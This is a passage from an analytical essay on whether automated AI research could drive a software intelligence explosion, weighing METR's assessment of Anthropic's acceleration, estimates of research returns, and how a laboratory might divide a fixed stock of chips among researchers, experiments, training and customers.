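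Outsiders can't check most of this. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to judge whether experiment compute was limiting research. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

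Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the conclusion and thinks METR was implying a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but the public case depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, in an otherwise unchanged trend.

If Anthropic's progress doubled because of AI, its researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) does the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through both software and training compute. If each contributed half of the old rate and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. If software had contributed two thirds, it would have to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of 2× to 3×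 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra then assumes σ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress, or 4× to 9×. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises the figure needed today to perhaps 10×. Anthropic employees have informally reported about 12×. Cotra compares a 10× gain to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that the company could have matched it by hiring any number of people.

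Other estimates of the gain in labour are lower. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model that Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. When Anthropic suggested a fourfold gain, Ryan Greenblatt considered even that very unlikely in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt's standard was demanding, since AI assistance would have to be worth four hours of every employee's work for each hour they worked, in meetings as well as in coding.

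METR's finding could considerably narrow the plausible range of σ. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour can raise the pace of software progress by more than 2×, so a rise of 2.5× to 3× from labour alone would rule out those values. This inference holds only if Anthropic's experiment compute kept growing at its old rate while its researchers sped up.

### How much of the speed-up came from chips

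Tadepalli argues that it probably didn't. A chip used for experiments becomes more valuable when there are more ideas to test, so a company whose researchers become twice as productive has a strong reason to double their compute as well. Tadepalli uses a production function that Greenblatt had proposed:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If research compute kept growing at its old rate, labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to double software progress. If compute rises in step with labour, doubling both is enough, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR attributed to AI in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, with the other 20% due to other causes.

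METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but research compute is a separate quantity. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one Anthropic researcher who said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Another described trying ten ideas at once to see what worked. Both remarks are consistent with Anthropic running many more experiments.

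The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. To get more chips for research, Anthropic must buy or rent them or take them from training and customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. According to Barlark, Tadepalli accepts this but calculates that the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute for labour's share to reach 80%. That would mean that after a full year Anthropic had made less than a third of the adjustment that was in its interest, which is hard to believe of a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute. Still, no published data show whether Anthropic's research compute grew faster after October 2025 than before, and such data would do more to settle the dispute than further modelling.

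Part of the disagreement may be about how to divide credit between AI and the extra chips. METR could reasonably credit AI with the chips' effect, because they only became so useful once AI had made ideas easy to test. This choice makes little difference to a forecast of Anthropic's progress, but it matters a lot for a laboratory that can't get more chips. If AI's own share is 44%, the doubling shrinks to a speed-up of about 1.4×, and even that is relative to a historical rate that also relied on a growing stock of chips.

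The same objection applies to METR's forecast that experiment compute would not be a serious bottleneck for the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks the forecast is correct because Anthropic can keep adding research compute. It therefore gives little reason to expect that a laboratory whose chip deliveries have stopped would avoid a bottleneck.

Another objection is that AI assistance may not have caused the acceleration. nostalgebraist suspects a late effect of reinforcement learning instead, and points to OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak for anyone to credit them with it. Progress at each company was roughly linear before and after its speed-up. Anthropic's speed-up is visible in public benchmark scores even without internal models, and the industry's best models did not speed up a second time to four times the original rate.

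METR allows for some of this, since it accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure is about why progress is still fast a year later, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement. A one-off change in training methods should keep progress steady at its new pace, while AI systems that keep getting better at research should speed it up further. Anthropic's scores over the next year will be better evidence than the few data points since October 2025, although a further acceleration could again come from a larger supply of research chips.

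### Experiments that could settle it

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reasonably complains that experts disagree widely about whether compute shortages would block a feedback loop, and that people need to know who is right. Historical data can't easily settle the question because labour, chips and the size of training runs have all grown together. An experiment could change one while holding the others constant.

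A laboratory could randomly assign similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare the improvements they found after a few months. It would need to test more than one reduced level, because both functions that fit the survey answer predict that a team with a tenth of its compute works at 60% of its normal pace. With a hundredth, the function with σ = 1 predicts 36% and the function with σ = 0.5 predicts 12%, a difference that should show up even in fairly noisy results.

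The opposite experiment would keep the number of chips constant and increase the number of researchers, which is inexpensive with AI agents. The NanoGPT speedrun already provides a suitable task with a clear score. Researchers could give groups of one, ten and a hundred agents the same total chip-hours for testing ideas, and measure how much further the larger groups got. Running the same number of agents faster would show how much speed helps, separately from the number of agents.

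These tests would mostly have to use small models, because a hundred trials at frontier scale would cost more than any laboratory would pay. Small models would miss algorithms whose benefits depend on scale, so the tests could overstate how well research effort replaces compute at the frontier. A laboratory could reduce this problem by having each team choose its best idea from small tests, then trying only those ideas at full scale. That would also measure how much more accurately better researchers can extrapolate from small runs than current methods do.

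## Dividing one set of chips among researchers, experiments and training

Automated researchers need chips to run, and a laboratory with a fixed stock has to take those chips from experiments, training or customers. The loss could be trivial or crippling, depending on how many researchers one chip can run. The example of the invented laboratory ignored this loss, because the laboratory kept all 300,000 of its experiment chips when it replaced 1,000 people with automated researchers doing 900 times as much work.

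### Researchers per chip

To produce one token, a model performs about 2 FLOP (a multiplication and an addition) for each active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses for that token. A model with 10^11 active parameters therefore needs about 2×10^11 FLOP per token. If ten tokens a second counts as human speed, one automated worker working at that speed needs about 2×10^12 FLOP per second.

Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so suppose utilisation is 10%. Half of the laboratory's million chips then deliver

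500,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.1 = 5×10^19 FLOP per second,

which is enough for 25 million workers, or 50 per chip. A model with 10^12 active parameters would give the laboratory 2.5 million workers, or 5 per chip.

The ten tokens a second is the weakest number here. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gets a similar figure from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second. But a model's token may accomplish less than a person's. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens for each second of the person's work. At 280 tokens a second, the estimate of 25 million workers falls to 900,000, and the estimate of 2.5 million falls to 90,000.

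The number of tokens needed to replace a second of human work also varies by task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, while AISI's simulated network attack took at least 30 million tokens to replace 20 hours of expert work, or more than 400 for each second of that work. Averaging over its two methods, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could run 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks the models can already do.

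OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and that its research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5's output, $600 buys 60 million tokens. Divided among three agents, that is 20 million tokens per agent-day, about 80 times the 240,000 tokens a person supposedly thinks in a day. The comparison is crude, because newer models have different prices and much of the bill may be for text the agents read. Still, it suggests that assuming ten tokens a second understates how many tokens agents use.

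The table shows how many chips the laboratory would need to match the labour of 900,000 people, the amount that Forethought's definition of full automation implies for a staff of 1,000.

| Active parameters | Tokens per second to match a person | Workers per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 10 | 50 | 18,000 |
| 10^12 | 10 | 5 | 180,000 |
| 10^11 | 280 | 1.8 | 500,000 |
| 10^12 | 280 | 0.18 | 5 million |

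In the first case, the extra labour would use only a small share of the laboratory's chips. In the last, a 900-fold increase in labour would need five times as many chips as the laboratory has, so the actual increase would have to be much smaller.

### Training runs in days of the whole stock

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes 2 of these, and working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about 4. At 40% utilisation, the laboratory's chips together perform 3.5×10^25 FLOP a day.

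| Training run | Time on the whole stock | Share of the stock for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 hours | 0.3% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 days | 3% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 days | 29% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 289 days | Impossible |

If a new generation of models needs 10^26 FLOP, the laboratory can train one every few months and take little compute away from research. At 10^28 FLOP, training one model would take nine and a half months on all the laboratory's chips and more than two and a half years on 30% of them, so training would compete with everything else the laboratory does.

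Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the tradeoff seems mild at present. But training takes more chip time than the table suggests. If half of a 10^26 FLOP run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would take 7.2 days of the whole stock instead of 2.9. Laboratories also make trial runs to prepare for a big one, and Epoch AI leaves these out when it estimates the cost of a final training run.

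A bigger training run also tends to produce a model that takes more compute to use. With 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP trains a model with about 9×10^11 parameters, and 10^28 FLOP trains one with about 9×10^12. The laboratory could run only a tenth as many copies of the second model. Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the extra compute needed but don't eliminate it.

### The best split between researchers and experiments

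Leave training and customers aside for the moment, and let s be the share of the remaining chips that runs researchers. If labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, then

pace ∝ s^α × (1 − s)^(1−α).

Moving a few more chips to the researchers raises the first factor at a proportional rate of α/s and lowers the second at a proportional rate of (1−α)/(1−s). The split is best when these rates are equal, which happens at s = α. Under Greenblatt's proposed production function, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, the laboratory should run researchers on 55% of these chips and experiments on 45%.

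The best split does not depend on how many researchers each chip can run. If each researcher needs a tenth as much compute, the pace of research rises by the same factor at every split.

A penalty on parallel labour does change it. With α = 0.5 and the penalty of 0.6 from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the exponent on the researchers' chips is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, while the exponent on experiments stays at 0.5. The best share is each exponent divided by their sum, so researchers get

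0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

But the paper uses that formula to estimate the first jump in speed after full automation. Its main simulation instead applies the 0.6 to labour and compute together, which makes both exponents 0.3 and the best split 50:50. The right choice depends on what causes the penalty. If thirty researchers get in each other's way because they have to coordinate, the penalty should apply only to labour. If they have the same ideas, they will also run the same experiments, so it should apply to both labour and compute.

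The laboratory loses little if its split is somewhat wrong. With exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, any split that gives researchers between 25% and 80% of the chips achieves more than 80% of the best possible pace. If the right share is 37.5% and the laboratory chooses 55%, it loses about 5% of the best pace. Extreme splits lose much more. With only 2% of the chips running researchers, the pace would be less than a quarter of the best.

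This tolerance depends on the exponents staying the same when the number of researchers is very large. If each doubling of that number adds less than the one before, as Trammell's objection in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) implies, the exponent on labour falls and the laboratory should move chips from researchers to experiments. An exponent estimated from companies with about a thousand researchers is weak evidence of its value with 25 million.

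### If thought and experiments cannot replace each other

The flat optimum disappears when the elasticity σ is far from 1. Let w be the number of human-equivalent workers that one chip can run. The laboratory started with 300 experiment chips per human researcher, and if labour and compute had equal weight at that starting point, the best split is

s / (1 − s) = (300w)^(σ−1).

The best division now depends heavily on how many chips it takes to run each researcher. When σ is below 1, researchers that need few chips each should get a smaller share of the total, because the laboratory soon has all the labour it can use and is short only of experiments. When σ is above 1, they should get a larger share, because they can do the work of experiments with fewer chips. The table compares the researchers considered above that need the fewest and the most chips.

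| Elasticity (σ) | Researchers' share, 50 workers per chip | Researchers' share, 0.18 workers per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 98% |

At σ = 0, each researcher needs exactly 300 experiment chips, and the laboratory should run only enough researchers to keep those chips in use. At σ = 2, it should run almost no experiments, which is implausible because the field still learns most of what it knows from them.

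The evidence on σ is too poor for this table to show the right split, but a laboratory wouldn't need the table to find it. It could move a few per cent of its chips from experiments to researchers for a month, see whether it found more improvements or fewer, and keep moving chips in whichever direction helped. Such small shifts are easy to reverse.

Chips seem to move easily between research uses. In August 2026, new security rules restricted OpenAI's work on its Astra models, and the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. These figures don't measure research results, so some of the replacement work may have been much less useful than the Astra work.

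### Training as an investment

Chips given to researchers and experiments contribute to this month's progress. A training run takes chips from both and contributes nothing until it ends, so its value depends on how long the laboratory uses the model afterwards.

Suppose a run takes d days of the whole stock, and the finished model raises the pace of research to m times its old level. The laboratory gives up d days of research and then gains m − 1 extra days for each day of use, so the run pays for itself after

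d / (m − 1) days.

If the new model doubles effective labour and α is 0.5, m is about 1.41. The laboratory then takes a week to make up for the compute used in a run of 10^26 FLOP, and nearly two years for a run of 10^28 FLOP.

Two years is far too long if progress is fast, because a better model will replace this one well before then. The same pressure limits how long a run should last. Suppose the laboratory wants the best model it can get by a certain date, and that a run uses the methods available on the day it starts. A run lasting T years gets compute in proportion to T, but its methods are T years old when it ends. Its effective compute is therefore proportional to

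T × e^(−hT),

where h is the natural logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain. This is largest when T = 1/h.

| Efficiency gain per year | Longest sensible run | Compute, using the whole stock |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 332 days | 1.1×10^28 FLOP |
| 10× | 159 days | 5.5×10^27 FLOP |
| 100× | 79 days | 2.7×10^27 FLOP |

If progress is 10× a year, the hypothetical laboratory should not start a 289-day run, because it would get a better model by spending the first four months on research and the remaining time on training. Laboratories can make somewhat longer runs worthwhile by adding better data or a new post-training method partway through.

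Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) examines how retraining affects a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software. Its median guess is that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For a whole cycle of research and retraining to take half as long, training must also take half as long. The laboratory can halve training time by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. Doubling the pace then requires six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so progress accelerates about 20% more slowly.

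That answer assumes laboratories have been shortening their runs all along. Forethought also made a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly, after a 100-day training run of 10^29 FLOP, and half of the compute goes to continual retraining. Progress is slow to start because the new training has to add to a very large total. After 60 days the effective training compute has risen only from 1.0×10^29 to 1.6×10^29, although it reaches 1.3×10^30 by day 200. If software must double three times before its pace doubles, the equations run off to infinity after 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. With an initial run of 30 days, the second figure falls to 10 months. (Some real limit would of course stop progress before infinity.)

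The invented laboratory would need almost eight years to perform 10^29 FLOP, so it could not feasibly run that version of the scenario. A laboratory whose runs take 10^26 FLOP would not need to spend half its compute on retraining, and would lose much less time. It can also improve finished models through post-training and better tools, without retraining them from scratch.

Training is sequential, which sets a harder limit. Each update to the parameters depends on the one before, so using more chips means processing more text in each update, and beyond some point the extra text adds little. The laboratory probably could not finish a 10^26 FLOP run in three days, even with all its chips. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could cause a much larger slowdown if runs do not divide well among more chips.

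### Smaller models, trained for longer

A laboratory that plans to run millions of copies of a model should make it smaller than the size that minimises training compute, and train it on more text to compensate. The Chinchilla formula for loss gives the price:

| Size of model | Text needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Best for training | 1× | 1× |
| Half | 2.4× | 1.2× |
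| A third | 5.3× | 1.8× |
| A quarter | 12× | 2.9× |

No amount of text is enough for a model smaller than about a tenth of the original size, because the term for the number of parameters alone exceeds the target.

Halving the size of the model can quickly save more chip time than it uses. For a 10^26 FLOP run, the extra 21% of compute takes 600,000 chip-days. If half the stock runs workers, a model of half the size frees 250,000 chips for the same amount of work, which makes up the extra chip-days in less than three days. For a 10^28 FLOP run, it would take eight months. The calculation assumes that equal loss means equal usefulness for research, which may not hold, and that the laboratory has enough good text to avoid repeating any.

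Distillation can achieve something similar. The laboratory has to train a large model first, but it can then use the smaller distilled model for most tasks and keep the large one for the hardest.

### More thought per answer

Instead of training a better model, a laboratory can have its current model reason for longer before answering. This takes little compute at first but a lot over time, because the extra reasoning is repeated for every answer.

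Suppose, for illustration, that ten times as much reasoning per answer makes up for ten times less training. The laboratory can train a model with 10^27 FLOP, or train it with 10^26 FLOP and accept longer answers. The smaller run saves 26 million chip-days. But if half the laboratory's chips are generating those longer answers, 90% of their work, or 450,000 chip-days each day, goes to reasoning that the better-trained model would not need. The smaller run is therefore the better choice only if the laboratory replaces the model within 58 days.

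Fast progress favours using chips for thinking over training, because no model stays in use long enough to justify a large training run. Having only a few important questions to answer also favours thinking. For example, when automated researchers have to choose which of a hundred ideas to test at full scale, the laboratory can justify an enormous amount of thought on that one decision, because a bad choice wastes a large experiment. Routine code favours training instead, because millions of workers write it every day and a better-trained model that gets it right quickly would save a lot of chips.

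OpenAI faced a version of this choice with GPT-5, which very probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the methods behind reasoning models. Until about September 2024, most language models had used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model trained with the new methods, using $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, matches an earlier one that took $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.

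OpenAI could have made a better model by applying the new post-training methods to one as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the experiment compute, with competitors pressing it to release a model soon. Each trial of a post-training method takes longer and uses more chips on a larger model. A smaller model was also cheaper to run, but it is unclear how much this influenced OpenAI, because it could have distilled a large model into a smaller one instead.

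OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, despite the saving on the final run. These are Epoch AI's figures, which rest on press reports of OpenAI's projections. OpenAI got a better model from a smaller run partly by doing more experiments, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to take some from other work to run those experiments.

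Epoch AI expected the period of small runs to end soon. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, and once it matched pretraining compute, further growth would require a larger total budget. At Anthropic, at least, most runs were still below 10^26 FLOP more than a year later.

### The income lost by not serving customers

The laboratory can also free up chips by turning customers away. If a third of its chips serve customers, stopping would give everything else 50% more chips. If the extra chips were divided in proportion to existing shares, research would go about 38% faster, using the exponents of 0.3 and 0.5 from above.

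That is a useful gain, but the laboratory would have to pay for its chips some other way. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, which works out to between $13 billion and $26 billion a year for a million chips. A company that owns its chips would still have to pay for electricity and maintenance, but could go without customers for much longer than one that rents.

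Real companies depend heavily on this income. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Even with this income, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, because of a $5 billion bill for short-term compute (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

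Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, who paid it $4.5 billion. Moving all of the customer compute to research would have raised research compute by about 66% and eliminated that revenue. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 and no change in labour, software progress would have been about 26% faster.

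Anthropic could not reassign some of those chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own services, which Epoch AI estimates used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. A developer may have no operational control over such chips, even when it pays for them.

A laboratory that expected automated researchers to give it a decisive lead within a year might instead borrow against that prospect and use all its chips for research. But if chip deliveries had stopped for the whole industry, customers would be competing for a fixed supply of AI services and would presumably pay more, so the laboratory would lose more income by not serving them.

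### What laboratories do with their chips

Published budgets show a fairly stable division between research and customers, with research usually getting more.

| Company and period | Research and development compute | Compute for customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of $16.3 billion | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
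| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They had few paying customers for their size, which explains their high research shares better than any theory of how best to divide compute. Anthropic's research share rose to more than two thirds in the first half of 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget, but Epoch AI's breakdown between research and customers stops at 2025.

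Final training runs take a small share of research and development compute at the three companies with estimates. Denain and Wu put the share at 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Much of MiniMax's training went into video models, and without those its share is about 12%. Three companies are too few to show whether those behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not.

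These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments involve failed jobs and idle time between runs, so they probably get fewer FLOP per dollar than a final run, which would make the final run's share of the arithmetic somewhat higher than 10%.

If the hypothetical laboratory gave two thirds of its chips to research and a tenth of those research chips to final training runs, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 43 days, but a 10^28 FLOP run would take at least eleven years. Today's division of chips makes sense only for laboratories whose training runs are small compared with their stock of chips.

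No laboratory has published the share of its compute that runs automated researchers, but a rough guess is possible. If 2,000 researchers at OpenAI each used an average of $2,000 of inference a day, the bill would be about $1.5 billion a year, or 3% of the $50 billion budget. The headcount and the daily spending are both invented, and the daily spending is between OpenAI's median of $600 and the $7,000 that its heaviest tenth of users exceed. The share of actual chips would be smaller than 3%, because customer prices include a profit margin.

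A share that small is far below the 37.5% to 55% that is optimal in the simple models. The most obvious reason is that AI systems can't yet do all of a researcher's job. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Additional agents would therefore mostly wait for supervision. The low share would also be right if σ were well below 1, and present spending is consistent with both explanations.

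Spending on coding agents may not stay low for long. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on them was doubling roughly every month. Four more doublings would raise it from 3% of the budget to about half. Well before then, OpenAI would have to decide which experiments, training runs or customers should give up their chips, even with new ones still arriving.

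## How much of the headroom a feedback loop could reach

A laboratory that puts automated researchers to work on its own chips should find improvements quickly at first, because it suddenly has far more research labour. Further improvements then become harder to find. The fifth premise is that feedback from the improvements already made outweighs this growing difficulty for long enough that the laboratory can use much of the headroom.

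### Why the threshold is 1

The balance depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose a laboratory's automated researchers have done 1,000 years of work. Doubling that total takes another 1,000 years of work, and the doubling after that takes 2,000.

If r is 1, software efficiency doubles while the chips do the first 1,000 units of research. The chips can then do twice as much research a day, so the next 2,000 units take as long as the first 1,000 did. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice, so the chips do four times as much research a day and the next 2,000 units take half as long as the first 1,000. If r is 0.5, efficiency improves by only 1.4×, and the next 2,000 units take 1.4 times as long.

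Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. If r stayed above 1 forever, each doubling would be shorter than the last by at least a fixed proportion, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. No real software can do that, so a model of the loop needs a ceiling and an assumption about how r falls as the software approaches it.

### The median case by hand

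In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden calculate each doubling time from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel research labour doubles. Their median estimates are 0.3 for p and 1.2 for r at the start. With these values, a doubling of software adds enough labour to make research 23% faster (2^0.3) but makes the next doubling 19% harder (2^0.25), so the next doubling takes about 3.4% less time.

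They assume that software doubled every 3 months before full automation and that full automation makes this 8 times faster, so the first doubling takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days. The ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, or about 37 doublings. r starts at 1.2, and they subtract 1.2/37, or about 0.032, at every doubling so that it reaches zero at the ceiling.

| Doubling | r just before it | Time it takes | Time since the start |
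|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 0.38 months | 0.4 months |
| 8th | 0.97 | 0.33 months | 2.8 months |
| 20th | 0.58 | 0.67 months | 8 months |
| 24th | 0.45 | 1.4 months | 12 months |
| 30th | 0.26 | 12 months | 44 months |
| 33rd | 0.16 | 106 months | 18 years |

After six doublings, r is almost exactly 1 and the pace is only 14% above where it started. After that, r drops below 1. The thirteenth doubling takes about as long as the first, and the last one before the ceiling would take more than 14,000 years.

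This calculation treats a doubling of software as a doubling of effective compute, but Davidson and Houlden use a smaller unit. In their simulation, a doubling of software is an improvement equivalent to being able to run twice as many copies of the laboratory's AI system. They assume a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two of these doublings, because it also makes the copies more capable. If software doubles every 3 months and accounts for half of past progress, a year of total progress equals 8 doublings. The ceiling is 11 such years away, so it is 88 doublings away instead of 37.

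In these units, r falls below 1 after about 15 doublings, which is still a sixth of the way to the ceiling, or 1.8 OOMs. The pace peaks at 1.3 times its starting level. The laboratory gains about 4.4 OOMs, or 40% of its headroom, in the first year and takes about 19 months to get halfway.

Most of that first-year gain depends on the loop, even though the loop barely accelerates. If the extra labour arrived once and never grew, each doubling would take 19% longer than the one before, and the laboratory would gain only about 1.4 OOMs in a year. If r were 1 throughout, progress would continue at its initial pace and the laboratory would gain 4 OOMs.

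### From 1.4 to 1.2

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden think the best data come from Epoch AI's work on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then adjust this estimate in five ways.

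| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | Measured in computer vision |
| Efficient training also buys capability (×2) | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Post-training adds further gains (×1.45) | 4 | Judgement |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| The scale of hardware stops growing (×9/16) | 1.7 | Two measurements in image recognition |
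| Returns worsen before full automation (−0.5) | 1.2 | The guess about the ceiling |

The factor of 2 for capability is the largest upward step. It means that doubling effective training compute is as useful as doubling the number of copies twice. The machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and the productivity studies suggest 2.5. Both estimates are indirect, since neither measures what a better model adds to AI research.

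The correction for fixed scale has better support. Epoch AI found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it held the level of performance fixed. Davidson and Houlden attribute the whole difference to growth in hardware, but the target performance level and the choice of models could also explain part of it.

The last step uses the ceiling to set the starting value of r. If software is about 10 OOMs from its limits and r falls steadily to zero, it drops by 0.17 for each OOM of progress. The estimate allows for about three OOMs of progress by 2030. With a more distant ceiling, r therefore starts higher and falls more slowly, both of which help the loop.

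Keeping only the two steps that rest on measurements of AI progress gives an r of 1.4 × 9/16, or about 0.8, so the loop slows down from the start. That figure is too pessimistic as an estimate of all software progress, because it leaves out gains from post-training and from more capable researchers. But the case for acceleration then depends on the upward adjustments, which have the least data behind them.

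An appendix counts only reductions in the compute needed to run AI systems, in an attempt to avoid the problem. It lowers the estimate from 1.4 to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency can bring a smaller gain in running efficiency, then raises it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation and lower numerical precision. But it leaves out the downward adjustments made to the main estimate. The correction for fixed scale alone would reduce the appendix's range to between 0.6 and 1.1.

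### Other estimates of r

Forethought's earlier report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compared how quickly training efficiency doubled in several fields. It doubled every 4 months in the board game Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota, though these figures are rougher than those for image recognition and cover shorter periods. For language models, Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about 6 months, including post-training. They also looked at algorithms in general, where close to half of the families had seen essentially no improvement on large problems over several decades. This is a reason to doubt that AI software will keep its present returns as the field matures.

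*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects the published estimates and adds its own. Its efficiency figure is 1.07, the logarithm of annual growth in efficiency (about 2.5×) divided by the logarithm of annual growth in research staff (about 2.4×). The other estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

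| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |

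Most of the central values are slightly above 1, and most of the ranges extend below it. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them reuse the same few datasets. The figures for AI also come from years when laboratories were adding chips as well as people. If the chips produced part of the gain, dividing all of it by growth in staff makes r too high for a laboratory that has stopped adding chips.

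Tadepalli also objects to using a single r, because capability and efficiency cannot make up for each other. However efficiently AI systems run, the research tasks they can't do eventually limit the pace of research. The model therefore has one r for efficiency and another for capability, and progress keeps accelerating only if both exceed 1.

The capability estimate is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. It combines growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with data on how long such tasks take people. The efficiency estimate, 1.07, is much closer to the threshold. Both exceed 1 in 49% of the simulated cases, and efficiency is the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

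### What the simulations found

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with random values for four inputs: the initial speed-up (2× to 32×), r (0.4 to 3.6), p (0.15 to 0.6) and the distance to the ceiling (6 to 16 years of progress).

| Total progress at past rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

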